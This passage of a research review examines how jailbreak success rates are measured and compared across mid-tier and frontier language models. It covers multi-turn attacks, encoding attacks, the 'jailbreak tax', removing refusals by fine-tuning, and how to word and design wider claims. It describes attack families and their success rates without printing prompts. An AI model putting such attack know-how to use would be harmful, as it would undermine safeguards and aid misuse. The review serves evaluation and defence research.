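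The models also had different weaknesses. Tree search and persuasion together succeeded on 21.9% of attempts to get Opus 4.8 to help develop software exploits, but never on either Fable model. Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable to requests about psychological manipulation (45.6%), and Fable 5 to requests about misinformation (21.7%). Changing the mix of requests could therefore change the models' ranking, so a single ASR for each would omit many of the differences that a mid-tier result would have to predict.

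FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for either Opus 4.8 or Fable 5, but Franco found clear differences between them, especially on cybersecurity. These results are compatible because Franco's tree search could produce a new attack for every request, while FAR.AI looked for one fixed attack that worked across most of a domain. A model can resist every fixed attack in a large set and still comply with one request in ten when the attacker adapts.

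### One message or a whole conversation

Cisco, which sells AI security products, has published two reports that compare attacks in a single message with attacks spread over a conversation. Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, tested eight open-weight models, several of them mid-tier. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models. They call all 15 "frontier" models, although the group includes small variants such as GPT-5.4 Nano. Some of the results:

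| Model | Report | ASR, single message | ASR, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | open-weight, 2025 | 15.3% | 25.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | open-weight, 2025 | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| Phi-4 | open-weight, 2025 | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | open-weight, 2025 | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | closed, 2026 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | closed, 2026 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | closed, 2026 | 18.1% | 73.4% |
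| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | closed, 2026 | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | closed, 2026 | 34.2% | 88.3% |

Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast look equally vulnerable to single messages, but in conversations Nova 2 Lite is the most robust of the 15 closed models and Grok 4.1 Fast is the least. Among the open-weight models, Gemma 3 1B did worse than Phi-4 on single messages but much better in conversations. Across all eight open-weight models, the single-message and conversation rankings agree only loosely, with a Spearman correlation of about 0.62. A single-message ranking is therefore a poor guide to which models would resist a persistent attacker.

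These differences don't measure the effect of conversation alone, because the single-message and conversation tests used different prompts. The different prompts may be why the three Amazon models did better in conversations than on single messages, since conversation itself is unlikely to have made them safer.

Switching on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast lowered its ASR from 88.3% to 43.5% in conversations and from 34.2% to 24.0% in single messages. Anyone claiming that a result transfers to Grok 4.1 Fast would therefore need to specify whether reasoning was on.

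Both reports also used the same five conversation strategies, so comparing them gives a rough test of whether attack rankings carry over from open-weight to closed models. On the open-weight models, role-play had the lowest average success rate, about 62%, and the other four were between 64% and 66%. On the closed models, role-play had the highest rate, at 29.9%, and gradual escalation had the lowest, at 20.0%. The open-weight rates are too close together for their order to mean much, but that order did not predict which strategy would do best on the closed models.

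In *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025), Wu, Li and colleagues found a similar difference between developers. They ran seven attacks with 510 harmful requests on DeepSeek models and on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The DeepSeek models partly resisted attacks that use automated optimisation, but were more vulnerable to prompts written by people. The order of attack families in Franco's test may have been stable partly because all three models came from Anthropic.

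The attack success rate in conversations averaged 64% for the open-weight models and 28% for the closed ones, but this gap can't be attributed to open weights. The reports used different prompts and were half a year apart, and the ranges overlap almost completely, from 26% to 93% for the open-weight models and from 8% to 88% for the closed ones. The closed-model results are also for models without the system prompts and content filters of a finished product.

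Both reports have weaknesses in how they measured success. In the open-weight report, GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model by then, both wrote the attacks and scored the responses. The report gives 499 conversations across all models, or about 62 per model. That would be too few to try five strategies on each of its 96 harmful goals, and would leave a margin of error of about 12 percentage points for a success rate of 50%. The closed-model report uses Cisco's existing success labels without rechecking them.

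Cisco's commercial interest is another reason for caution about the absolute rates. Chang and colleagues used Cisco's own testing product and recommend that organisations buy protections of the kind Cisco sells, so high rates help its business. Cisco has less reason to favour one developer's model over another's, so the comparisons between models are probably more trustworthy than the rates.

### Open-weight and closed models in the same test

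In September 2025, CAISI, the US government centre, published an evaluation that put open-weight and closed models through the same tests. It compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four models from OpenAI and Anthropic (Werner, 2025, *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky*). Under a jailbreak, DeepSeek's models responded to 94% of malicious requests and the US models to 8%, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives ranges of 95% to 100% for DeepSeek's models and 5% to 12% for the US models. The two accounts may cover different models or sets of requests, but the gap is roughly tenfold in both.

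Some of that gap may come from safeguards outside the models. CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights, as TechRepublic notes, so DeepSeek's own filters were not active, while the US providers' filters may have been. The comparison also covers only one open-weight developer. It is good evidence that these DeepSeek models were easier to jailbreak than these US models, but not that open-weight models are always about ten times as vulnerable.

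In July 2026, CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open-weight model. GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the US models used for comparison, but appeared more resistant to jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested. NIST (2026), the agency that houses CAISI, points out that people who run the model themselves can get around its safeguards anyway, so this resistance matters most when someone else hosts it.

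F5 Labs (2026) scores open-weight and closed models on one security index, where higher means more secure. In July 2026, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 46.58, well above the closed Grok 4.3 at 16.25 but below Claude Sonnet 5 at 93.08. The latest flagship models differed much less in capability, with average performance ranging from about 38% to 53%. In August, Claude Fable 5 entered at the top of the security index and Grok 4.5 at the bottom, the same order that FAR.AI found. F5 Labs belongs to a security company with a commercial interest in AI security, but its agreement with FAR.AI's separate test makes it less likely that either test's method produced the order.

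The open-weight models named in these government evaluations are flagships, not mid-tier models. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April 2026, about eight months behind the frontier, whereas many jailbreak papers use models years behind. FAR.AI and Franco tested no open-weight models, and Cisco tested mid-tier models separately from closed ones. Among the studies covered so far, the 600 pairings by Panfilov and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison because they test the same attacks on small Llama models and on closed models such as o3. However, those closed models are now more than a year old.

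## Is a successful jailbreak equally harmful on a weak and a strong model?

Running the same attacks on weak and strong models can show which models comply more often, but not how much an attacker gains from each answer. A judge that counts every non-refusal as a success would include wrong answers that teach the attacker nothing.

### Answers that comply but don't help

*How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) describes several ways a response can fail without being a refusal. It may be unrelated to the request, be incoherent, or attempt an answer but contain factual errors or steps that nobody could carry out. Errors are the hardest to spot because it takes expertise to tell a workable plan from an unworkable one. *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (2024) found that many apparent jailbreaks were hallucinations, meaning the model had made up the content.

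*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* gives an early example. Another paper had reported a 43% success rate on GPT-4 for an attack that translates requests into a language with little training data. When the StrongREJECT researchers tried to reproduce this, most of the full responses were vacuous or incoherent. They argue that a model gives useful help only if it is both willing and able to, and their benchmark scores each response on both:

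score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A vague answer that sounds fairly convincing might get 0.2 for being specific and 0.6 for being convincing, for a score of 0.4. But a specific and convincing answer can still be wrong, so even this score doesn't show that a response would work.

Making a model more willing to comply with requests doesn't make it more capable. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) examined models that had stopped refusing after further training with reinforcement learning. Their responses looked compliant whether or not they could do what the user asked. When asked about things that don't exist, they almost always made up an answer.

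### Measuring the jailbreak tax

The jailbreak tax is the loss of task performance when a model answers under a jailbreak. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, introduced the term and defined it as a share of the model's normal accuracy:

jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) / baseline accuracy

If a model normally gets 80% of questions right, but only 60% of those it answers under a jailbreak, the tax is 20/80, or 25%. The 60% excludes refusals, so the tax measures the quality of the answers, not how often the attack works.

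Few people can grade answers to harmful requests, and publishing correct ones would be dangerous, so Nikolić and colleagues used maths and biology questions with known answers. They made models refuse these questions through an instruction in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), through fine-tuning, or by rewording maths problems to seem harmful. They then used eight jailbreaks to get past the refusals and checked whether the answers were correct.

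The tax varied widely between attacks. On Llama 3.1 70B, an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the request had a tax of 91% on school maths problems, cutting accuracy from 93.9% to about 8%. An attack that fills the prompt with examples of compliance reduced accuracy very little. Simply countering the instruction to refuse also had little effect on accuracy, which suggests that the losses came from the attacks and not from the training or instructions that made the model refuse.

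A high success rate didn't guarantee good answers. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, some attacks got past the refusals more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. The drop in accuracy wasn't consistently larger on harder maths problems than on easy ones.

In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object that maths and biology questions may not represent real malicious requests. For example, a maths problem has one right answer, while a harmful plan can be partly useful. Nikolić and colleagues suggest that developers could give researchers access to versions of their models without safety training, to provide a baseline for genuinely harmful tasks.

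### A smaller tax on stronger models

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether the tax depends on capability. The researchers, from Anthropic, applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models on five multiple-choice benchmarks, which mostly cover biology. They tested the strongest model, Opus 4.6, both normally and at its maximum thinking effort. For each jailbreak and for the baseline, they tried ten ways of prompting the model and kept the best result.

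| Model | Average accuracy, no jailbreak | Average accuracy, jailbroken | Average relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.7% |

(The last column is the average of the five benchmarks' relative losses, so it differs slightly from what the other two columns would give.)

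The stronger models start with higher accuracy and lose less of it when jailbroken. At maximum thinking effort, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 did better on every benchmark than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

Most of Opus 4.6's remaining loss at maximum effort comes from one benchmark, on planning DNA cloning experiments, where accuracy fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. The average loss on the other four benchmarks was about 3.5%. The cloning result is less certain than the others because its published accuracies are consistent with a test of only 33 questions.

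Accuracy fell more on reasoning than on recall. Averaged over all the models, it fell by 12.0% on a test that mostly needs recall of biological facts and by 21.8% on GPQA, where working through the problem helps most. Five benchmarks are too few to establish that reasoning explains the difference, since they also differ in subject and question length.

Encoded requests explain much of the difference between models. Of the 28 jailbreaks, 19 encode the question in some way, and Haiku 4.5 often couldn't decode it, whereas Opus 4.5 could. For the other jailbreaks, the loss fell sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 and stayed below 10% for the stronger models. A set with fewer encoded attacks would therefore probably have shown smaller average losses.

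Nikolić and colleagues found no such trend among Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. This may be because they used different attacks. In the attacks with the highest tax, a second model rewrote the request, and a more capable target can't restore details removed by the rewriting. Another possible reason is that the Llama models were weaker. The largest scored 82.8% on the biology recall test without a jailbreak, about the same as Haiku 4.5 (82.2%), the weakest model in the Anthropic study. The tax may start to fall only above that level. Nobody has run the same attacks on both sets of models.

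The Anthropic study is also limited because it tested models from only one developer and used harmless multiple-choice questions in place of harmful tasks. It may also overstate how much accuracy an attacker could keep, because it used an answer key to choose the best of ten prompting methods, and a real attacker wouldn't have one.

A jailbreak that only slightly lowers a model's performance on exam questions may lower it more on longer tasks. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues tried nine jailbreaks on a version of Opus 4.6 that doesn't refuse requests, using 30 open-ended biology tasks that it had to complete as an agent with tools. Performance fell by 40% on average, with losses ranging from 1.7% to 75.6% across the jailbreaks. The researchers had adapted the jailbreaks only roughly to this setting, so a more determined attacker might lose less performance.

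### What refusals hold back

Another way to compare models is to remove their refusals altogether and measure what they can then do. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI did this with five Llama 3 models of 1 to 405 billion parameters. In one method, they fine-tuned each model on just 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. In another, they edited the parameters to cancel the internal activity associated with refusal, but they couldn't do this on the largest model.

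They measured compliance with 283 requests related to biological weapons, and accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions about related biology. Multiplying the two gives their estimate of what an attacker could get from the model:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

The safety gap is the change in this estimate when the safeguards are removed. Accuracy rose with size, from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. Compliance was typically below 5% before removal and up to 95% afterwards. At 95% compliance, effective dangerous capability would be about 0.52 for the smallest model and 0.81 for the largest.

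Even these figures understate the difference, because the questions have four options and a model can guess. A model that knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest at random will have an accuracy of:

accuracy = *k* + 0.25 × (1 − *k*)

An accuracy of 55% corresponds to *k* = 40%, and 85% to *k* = 80%. On this rough measure of knowledge, the largest model scores twice as high as the smallest.

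With safeguards in place, most of the models scored below 0.05 whatever their size, though Llama 3.3 70B scored higher because it complied more often. A test of the models as released would therefore have shown little difference between most of them, even though the larger ones could provide much more harmful help once their refusals were removed. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, FAR.AI's summary of the work, reports the same pattern for chemistry.

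Dombrowski and colleagues also found a widening gap in the Qwen2.5 family, but two model families aren't enough to show that the pattern is general. Their estimate multiplies two averages from different sets of questions, so it will be too high if a model knows less about the dangerous requests than about the harmless questions. Removing safeguards changes a model's parameters, while a jailbreak leaves them unchanged and may make the model less capable. The results show how much harmful capability a model's refusals block, but a particular jailbreak may unlock only part of it.

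### From successes to usable answers

A success rate and the quality of the answers can be combined in one figure:

share of requests with a usable answer = ASR × share of successes that are usable

In this hypothetical comparison, researchers send 1,000 harmful requests to each of two models and count every non-refusal as a success:

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 40% | 5% |
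| Successes | 400 | 50 |
| Share of successes that are usable | 10% | 90% |
| Usable answers | 40 | 45 |
| Share of all requests | 4.0% | 4.5% |

The weak model's attack success rate (ASR) is eight times as high as the strong model's, but the strong model gives a slightly larger number of usable answers. If both models had an ASR of 40%, the strong model would give nine times as many usable answers as the weak one.

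The second factor depends on both the model's ability and the jailbreak tax. If the weak model never refused, it might give usable answers to 20% of the requests, and a jailbreak tax of 50% would reduce that to 10%. The strong model might give usable answers to 95% of the requests, and a tax of about 5% would reduce that to 90%.

This calculation only makes sense if the ASR counts all compliant answers, usable or not. If the judge already counts only complete and correct answers, multiplying by the usable share would lower the weak model's score twice for the same bad answers.

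### Why equal shares can still mean unequal risk

Usable answers also differ in how much they help an attacker. StrongREJECT uses requests that a person with internet access could answer within an hour, partly so that the responses would be safe to publish. On such requests, either model saves the attacker an hour at most. A strong model may also be able to answer questions that would otherwise take an expert, but a test of easy requests can't show this. Two models could therefore give the same share of usable answers in the test and pose very different risks outside it.

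The weak model's jailbroken answers are also hard to rely on, because nine out of ten are useless and an attacker without expertise may not be able to tell which one to trust. An expert could, but needs the model less. The problem grows when a project has several steps. Suppose it needs usable answers to five questions, the jailbreak works on all five, and the answers are independent. The chance that all five are usable is 59% (0.9⁵) with the strong model and 0.001% (0.1⁵) with the weak one.

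Jailbreaks of a frontier system can also be less harmful than those of a weak model. As the attack times from Davies showed, a system can be much harder to jailbreak for biological misuse than for other harms. If a frontier system's successful jailbreaks are mostly in the less protected categories, its 4.5% could involve less serious harm than the weak model's 4.0%. To compare the risks, researchers would need the share of usable answers for each type of harm and an estimate of how much those answers add to what an attacker could already find or do.

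## How should a claim from mid-tier models be worded, and what would support a wider one?

A test of a few small open-weight models can fully support some claims about jailbreaks but barely support others. *Comparison requires valid measurement* distinguishes three kinds of claim. A descriptive statement reports what happened in the test. An inferential claim extends the result to requests or models outside it. An evaluative claim adds a judgement, such as that one attack is better or one system safer, so it also depends on whether the measured quantity is a good indicator of "better" or "safer". The same percentage can appear in all three, so readers can tell which one the researchers mean only from the wording.

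### Five claims and what each one needs

Suppose researchers test attack A on eight open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different developer, using 100 harmful requests. The table gives two ways to word each claim, using hypothetical numbers.

| Claim | Sound wording | Overstated wording |
|---|---|---|
| The attack worked at least once | "Attack A got model M to give a harmful answer, which two people confirmed." | "Attack A defeats safety training." |
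| It works at this rate on these models and settings | "It succeeded on 34 of 100 requests to model M, with one response each (95% interval 25% to 44%)." | "Attack A has a 34% success rate." |
| It works on models of this kind | "It succeeded at least sometimes on all eight models, so we expect it to work on most open-weight models of this size." | "Attack A works on LLMs." |
| Attack A beats attack B generally | "With ten responses per request, A succeeded more often than B on all eight models." | "Attack A outperforms attack B." |
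| Frontier systems are vulnerable | "We tested no frontier system. These results are a reason to try attack A on one." | "Even the most advanced AI systems are vulnerable." |

One harmful answer that someone has checked is enough to show that an attack can work, and a small study can supply that as well as a large one. *Comparison requires valid measurement* calls this use of adversarial testing a type of "existence proof". A flag from an automated judge isn't enough. In Biroli's study, people who checked responses without seeing the judge's verdicts found that only 14% of those the main judge had flagged on Qwen2.5-3B were harmful. At that rate, someone would have to read 20 flagged responses to have a 95% chance of finding a real success.

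A small study can also establish a rate, provided it states the requests, response budget, model settings and judge that produced it.

A claim about models of this kind requires testing several of them, because sending more requests to each model can't make up for testing too few. Niloy and Rahaman's seven models gave a prediction interval of 6% to 71% for an eighth. Researchers with data like that can say that an attack probably works on most similar models, but not how often it works. If an attack works on all eight models in a fair sample, the share of similar models on which it never works is probably below 31%.

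To support a general ranking of two attacks, researchers have to give both the same budget, tune both equally well and check that the judge is equally accurate on both. "Outperforms" also implies that one attack is better, when it might succeed more often only because it makes many more calls to a second model. Nguyen and colleagues' rankings reversed when they changed the budgets, and they write that their results "do not establish a general ranking of attack methods".

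A study of mid-tier models can supply a hypothesis about frontier systems and some prompts to try on them. One confirmed success on a frontier system is enough to prove that system vulnerable, even if the attack never worked on a smaller model. But "frontier systems are vulnerable" may also mean that most of them are, or that attacks often succeed with all safeguards running, and each of those claims needs its own evidence.

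### Models with the same training data can break differently

A claim about "models of this kind" can be wide even when the models are closely related. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (not the Cisco team of the same name) tested this in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), using 150 models with 1 billion parameters each. They started with 75 models from an earlier project, which had pretrained three on each of 25 datasets. The three models for each dataset differed only in a random seed, which set their starting parameters and the order of the data. Chang and colleagues then gave each of the 75 models the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time.

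They then sent each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts to every model 20 times and measured how often each prompt got a response that wasn't a refusal. Some prompts put a harmful request into one of 91 attack templates, so they could also compare templates.

| What two models share | Correlation between their rates, prompt by prompt | Same template works best on both | A lead of 10 to 20 points between two templates reverses |
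|---|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 67% of pairs | 2.2% of the time |
| The same data, but different runs | 0.811 | 27% of pairs | 25.3% of the time |
| Neither | 0.779 | not given | 26.6% of the time |

Most of the drop comes from repeating the pretraining, and also changing the data adds little. If attack A beats attack B by 15 points on one model, the order has about a one-in-four chance of reversing on a model retrained on the same data. Even leads of more than 20 points reversed 8.9% of the time. A ranking from a single model is therefore weak evidence that A beats B, even for models with the same training.

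The 27% figure makes the results look less stable than they are. Two models can easily differ on which of 91 templates works best when the top few are close, and each template had only 5 to 24 prompts. On the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model, a model from another run on the same data complied only about 7% less often. A strong jailbreak on one of these models therefore usually worked well on models from the other runs, though the ranking of jailbreaks changed.

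Models also differed in how often jailbreaks worked overall. The training data accounted for 49% of these differences, the pretraining run for 32%, and the order of the safety-training examples for the remaining 19%. A model's average rate was typically about 3.4 percentage points from the long-run average for its dataset, and the datasets differed by about as much. If Chang and colleagues had compared two datasets using one model from each, they would have ranked the datasets in the wrong order 23% of the time.

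The automated judge missed many refusals, and correcting for this cut the average success rate from 53% to about 28%. The main pattern remained when two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models by hand. It also appeared in models with 150 million and 300 million parameters. Nobody has repeated the experiment at frontier scale, where pretraining runs might differ more or less than these do.

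### How three papers state their limits

In a September 2026 paper on repeated sampling, Biroli restricts the claims to open-weight models of intermediate size. Biroli also lists as a limitation the use of one main set of requests, all in English, and warns that the absolute results depend on the judge and aren't rates of harm as people would judge it. The evidence supports that warning, because the judge made errors in both directions. People also found that about 3% of the responses that two judges had passed were harmful. Because the judges passed the great majority of responses, the harmful ones they missed could outnumber those they caught.

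The form of Biroli's law is better supported than the rates. Biroli fitted it to results from up to 100 variations of each request and used it to predict results for 10,000. On two Qwen models, the predictions were about as accurate with a second, much stricter judge as with the first.

In most of the experiments, Biroli added random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which an outsider can't do on a closed system. The paper's limitations section should give this restriction more emphasis. A version that changes characters in the prompt, and needs no such access, followed the same structure. Biroli also uses the law to advise developers on how to strengthen their models. This advice goes beyond the stated limits because it addresses developers in general but rests on five models with at most 9 billion parameters.

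*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (May 2026) describes its position as "likely to generalise beyond our specific empirical scope". Its experiments tested two attack families on up to three small models with 100 requests. The claim is justified if "position" means that researchers should report every variant they test, and it then barely depends on the experiments. On any system, including a frontier one, the best variant can't score below the average, and all the variants together can't succeed on fewer requests than the best one alone.

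There is little evidence on how much an attack's best variant outperforms the average. This gap, as measured by the Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM), was much wider for the encoding attack than for iterative refinement, and it also depends on which variants the researchers include. For the encoding attack on Mistral-7B, the VSM is 0.80 over all 36 variants, but it would be 0.19 over only the six that share one particular setting, whose success rates range from 49% to 81%. Nothing in the paper shows what the VSM would be on a frontier system. A better sentence would be: "Any single result can hide differences between variants, but we don't know how large those differences are on frontier systems."

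Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025; not the *Jailbroken* team) leave open whether their results carry over to frontier models in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They built an automated search for failures such as data leaks and tool misuse, a broader target than jailbreaks. With the same number of queries for each approach, the search found 47 confirmed failures in the open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 23 for the best rival method and 12 for three human experts. As future work, they propose testing whether failures found on this model predict failures in GPT-4-class, Claude, Gemini and other models. They are right to leave the question open, because results from one model can't answer it.

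The paper's wording is looser elsewhere. Wei and colleagues say that extra experiments "suggest that the trends are not unique to one model family". Those experiments only checked trends on Llama-2-13B and Claude-2, both from 2023, so they could support the cautious "not unique" but little more. The conclusion then states that the method finds more failures than experts and rival methods, but omits the necessary qualifier "on GPT-OSS-20B", the only model used in the main comparison.

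Other papers state their limits plainly in one sentence. *The Great Pretender* calls it "an open empirical question" whether its results extend to closed models with heavier safety training. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), which tests combinations of defences on two open-weight models, says more bluntly, "Nothing here establishes that the same structure holds at frontier scale". Such a sentence is most useful in the abstract, beside the result it qualifies, because many readers never reach the limitations section.

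### What small models are good for

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a result because it comes from a 7-billion-parameter model. The claim that an attack won't work on a frontier system also needs evidence, and it would sometimes be wrong. Some prompts found on an open-weight model have worked on most requests to GPT-5.

Small models are often the only practical way to test why something happens. Chang and colleagues needed 75 pretraining runs. They cite an earlier project where each run of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 hours on an A100 processor, so 75 runs of that size would take more than a million hours. At 1 billion parameters, they could even rerun one model's pretraining twice from its original seed, which nobody outside a frontier company could do with that company's models. If the seed explained why models from one run shared weaknesses, the reruns should have matched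 the original closely. Instead, models with the same seed had a correlation of 0.844, close to the 0.814 for different seeds and well below the 0.985 for models from a single run. Small differences in how the hardware carried out the same training were apparently enough to produce different weaknesses.

A small study can also expose a faulty metric. In Nguyen and colleagues' test of repeated plain requests to Llama 2-7B, keyword matching counted every request as a success, twice as many as the model judge did. Some responses were incoherent text containing words from the request. Keyword matching can't distinguish such text from harmful help on any model, so one clear demonstration is enough reason to distrust it as a measure of harm. But that demonstration doesn't establish how much the metric overstates the success rate on another model.

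The results are also useful to people who run these models. An organisation choosing a small model for a customer-service chatbot needs to know how that model behaves, and GPT-6 Astra's results won't show that. The tests stay relevant as long as the organisation uses the same weights, although new attacks may appear. Because no provider runs safeguards around the downloaded model, the results can show which protections the organisation has to add itself.

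Researchers can save money by developing a procedure on small models before running it on closed systems. But they shouldn't drop every attack that fails on the small models, since some attacks only work on models capable enough to follow them.

### A study that could support a wider claim

A follow-up study would publicly register its hypotheses and a fixed set of attacks before the first test. One useful hypothesis would be that, on each frontier system, prompts that worked on small models succeed more often than prompts that failed on small models. Testing this would answer the question Wei and colleagues left open, but researchers would have to replay failed prompts as well as successful ones. They would also have to say in advance which result would count against the hypothesis.

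In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the researchers couldn't measure one planned pair of defences because one of the two let no attacks through, so they added another pair and reported the change. Chang and colleagues also separate the predictions they made in advance from patterns they found afterwards. A plan for testing frontier systems should allow for attacks that never succeed, because two attacks that both score zero can't be ranked.

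A study meant to support a wider claim should test frontier systems from several developers, using attacks that weren't developed or tuned on any of them. It should also rerun the original small models under the same conditions, so that any difference between small and frontier models doesn't come from a change of method. Only a handful of companies make frontier systems, so the study could cover nearly all of the current ones. It could then report that an attack worked on, say, four of the five flagship systems available in a given month. That claim needs no extrapolation to untested systems, but it will go out of date when the companies release new ones.

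Researchers should collect the same number of responses per request for every attack on every system, and for the unmodified request as a baseline. Nguyen and colleagues point out that attacks given the same number of responses can still use different amounts of computing, because some also call other models, so the study should record those calls too. They recommend reporting success at several numbers of responses. Results for 1, 10 and 100 responses would show whether a system resists an attack or only takes more attempts to break. Researchers should both replay fixed prompts and run each method afresh on every system, since the two can give very different results.

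Researchers should check the judge on responses from each system and each attack. If they label 300 responses from a system as failed attempts and the judge flagged none of them as successes, its false-positive rate on that system is probably below 1%. Checking for missed successes is harder because the most robust systems may produce no successes, as Timm and colleagues found. The developer could supply harmful answers from a version of the model without safety training, which researchers could mix in with the other responses. The model that scores the final results shouldn't also have guided the attack, because that process may favor attacks that exploit its mistakes.

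The study should record the exact version of each system, the dates of the tests and the safeguards that were running. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for developers' tests of chemical and biological risks, has useful rules for reporting the safeguards on each version of a model tested, how hard the testers tried to get past them (for example, how long they spent looking for jailbreaks) and how far refusals affected the results. If developers agree, researchers should run the same attacks with the outer safeguards on and off, which would show how much of the resistance comes from the model itself.

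Such a study needs the companies' permission, since the terms of service of closed models may forbid it. The researchers should agree with each company in advance on what they may test and which accounts they will use. The company shouldn't be able to block publication, since the published results would then favour systems that did well.

The researchers should tell companies promptly about dangerous jailbreaks, even though a company may then patch its system before the tests are finished. If they date their records, they can analyse results from before and after a patch separately. They can also publish the rates without publishing the prompts. Chang and colleagues released the judge's label for each prompt but withheld the models' responses, and identified the prompts only by number and source. Maple and colleagues address the same trade-off in their benchmark report, in sections on protecting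 attack details and on access for auditors.

### How many requests and how many systems

On robust systems, success rates may be low, so the study has to distinguish small percentages. Suppose an attack's true success rates on two systems are 5% and 1%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level (80% power), the number of requests per system is roughly:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

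*n* = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0099) / 0.04² ≈ 280

With 280 requests, the researchers should expect about 14 successes on the first system and 3 on the second. With 50, they should expect 2 or 3 on the first and 0 or 1 on the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Several things change the number needed:

| Situation | Requests per system |
|---|---|
| Two systems, perfect judge | about 280 |
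| The same, with an exact test, which suits small counts better | about 330 |
| The same requests on both systems, in the most favourable case | about 190 |
| All 15 pairs among six systems, with a Bonferroni correction | about 510 |
| Two systems, with a judge that catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures | about 940 |

The judge's errors make the largest difference. With them, the measured rates would be about 9.3% and 5.9%, a smaller gap with more noise around it. Having people read the flagged responses would bring the number of requests needed per system back towards 280, and is probably cheaper than running 660 more requests on every system.

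The requests also have to be distinct, since 280 requests with many near-copies provide less information than 280 distinct ones. Testing one attack and its baseline on six systems, with 280 requests and ten responses to each, requires 33,600 responses, far fewer than Biroli drew from a single small model.

However many requests the study uses, a claim about frontier systems in general still depends mainly on how many systems it includes.

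### What to report

Most of these items come from *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Nguyen and colleagues and *STREAM (ChemBio)*. Researchers can report nearly all of them without running another experiment:

- **Models:** the name, size, exact version and test date of each, and whether the researchers ran downloaded weights or used the provider's service.
- **Safeguards:** which ones were running, and which ones the researchers couldn't determine.
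- **Requests:** how many, where they came from, and how the researchers checked that answering them would be harmful.
- **Attack:** the model on which the researchers developed it, and the results for every variant they tried.
- **Budget:** responses per request, the rule for stopping, calls to other models, and the result for unmodified requests with the same budget.
- **Judge:** the definition of success, and the rates of misses and false alarms for each model and attack.
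- **Uncertainty:** an interval for the models tested and, if the paper makes a claim about other models, a prediction interval as well.
- **Plan:** what the researchers fixed in advance, and what they changed.
- **Disclosure:** what they told the developers, and what they withheld from publication.
- **Scope:** the kind of model tested, named in the abstract in the same sentence as the main result.
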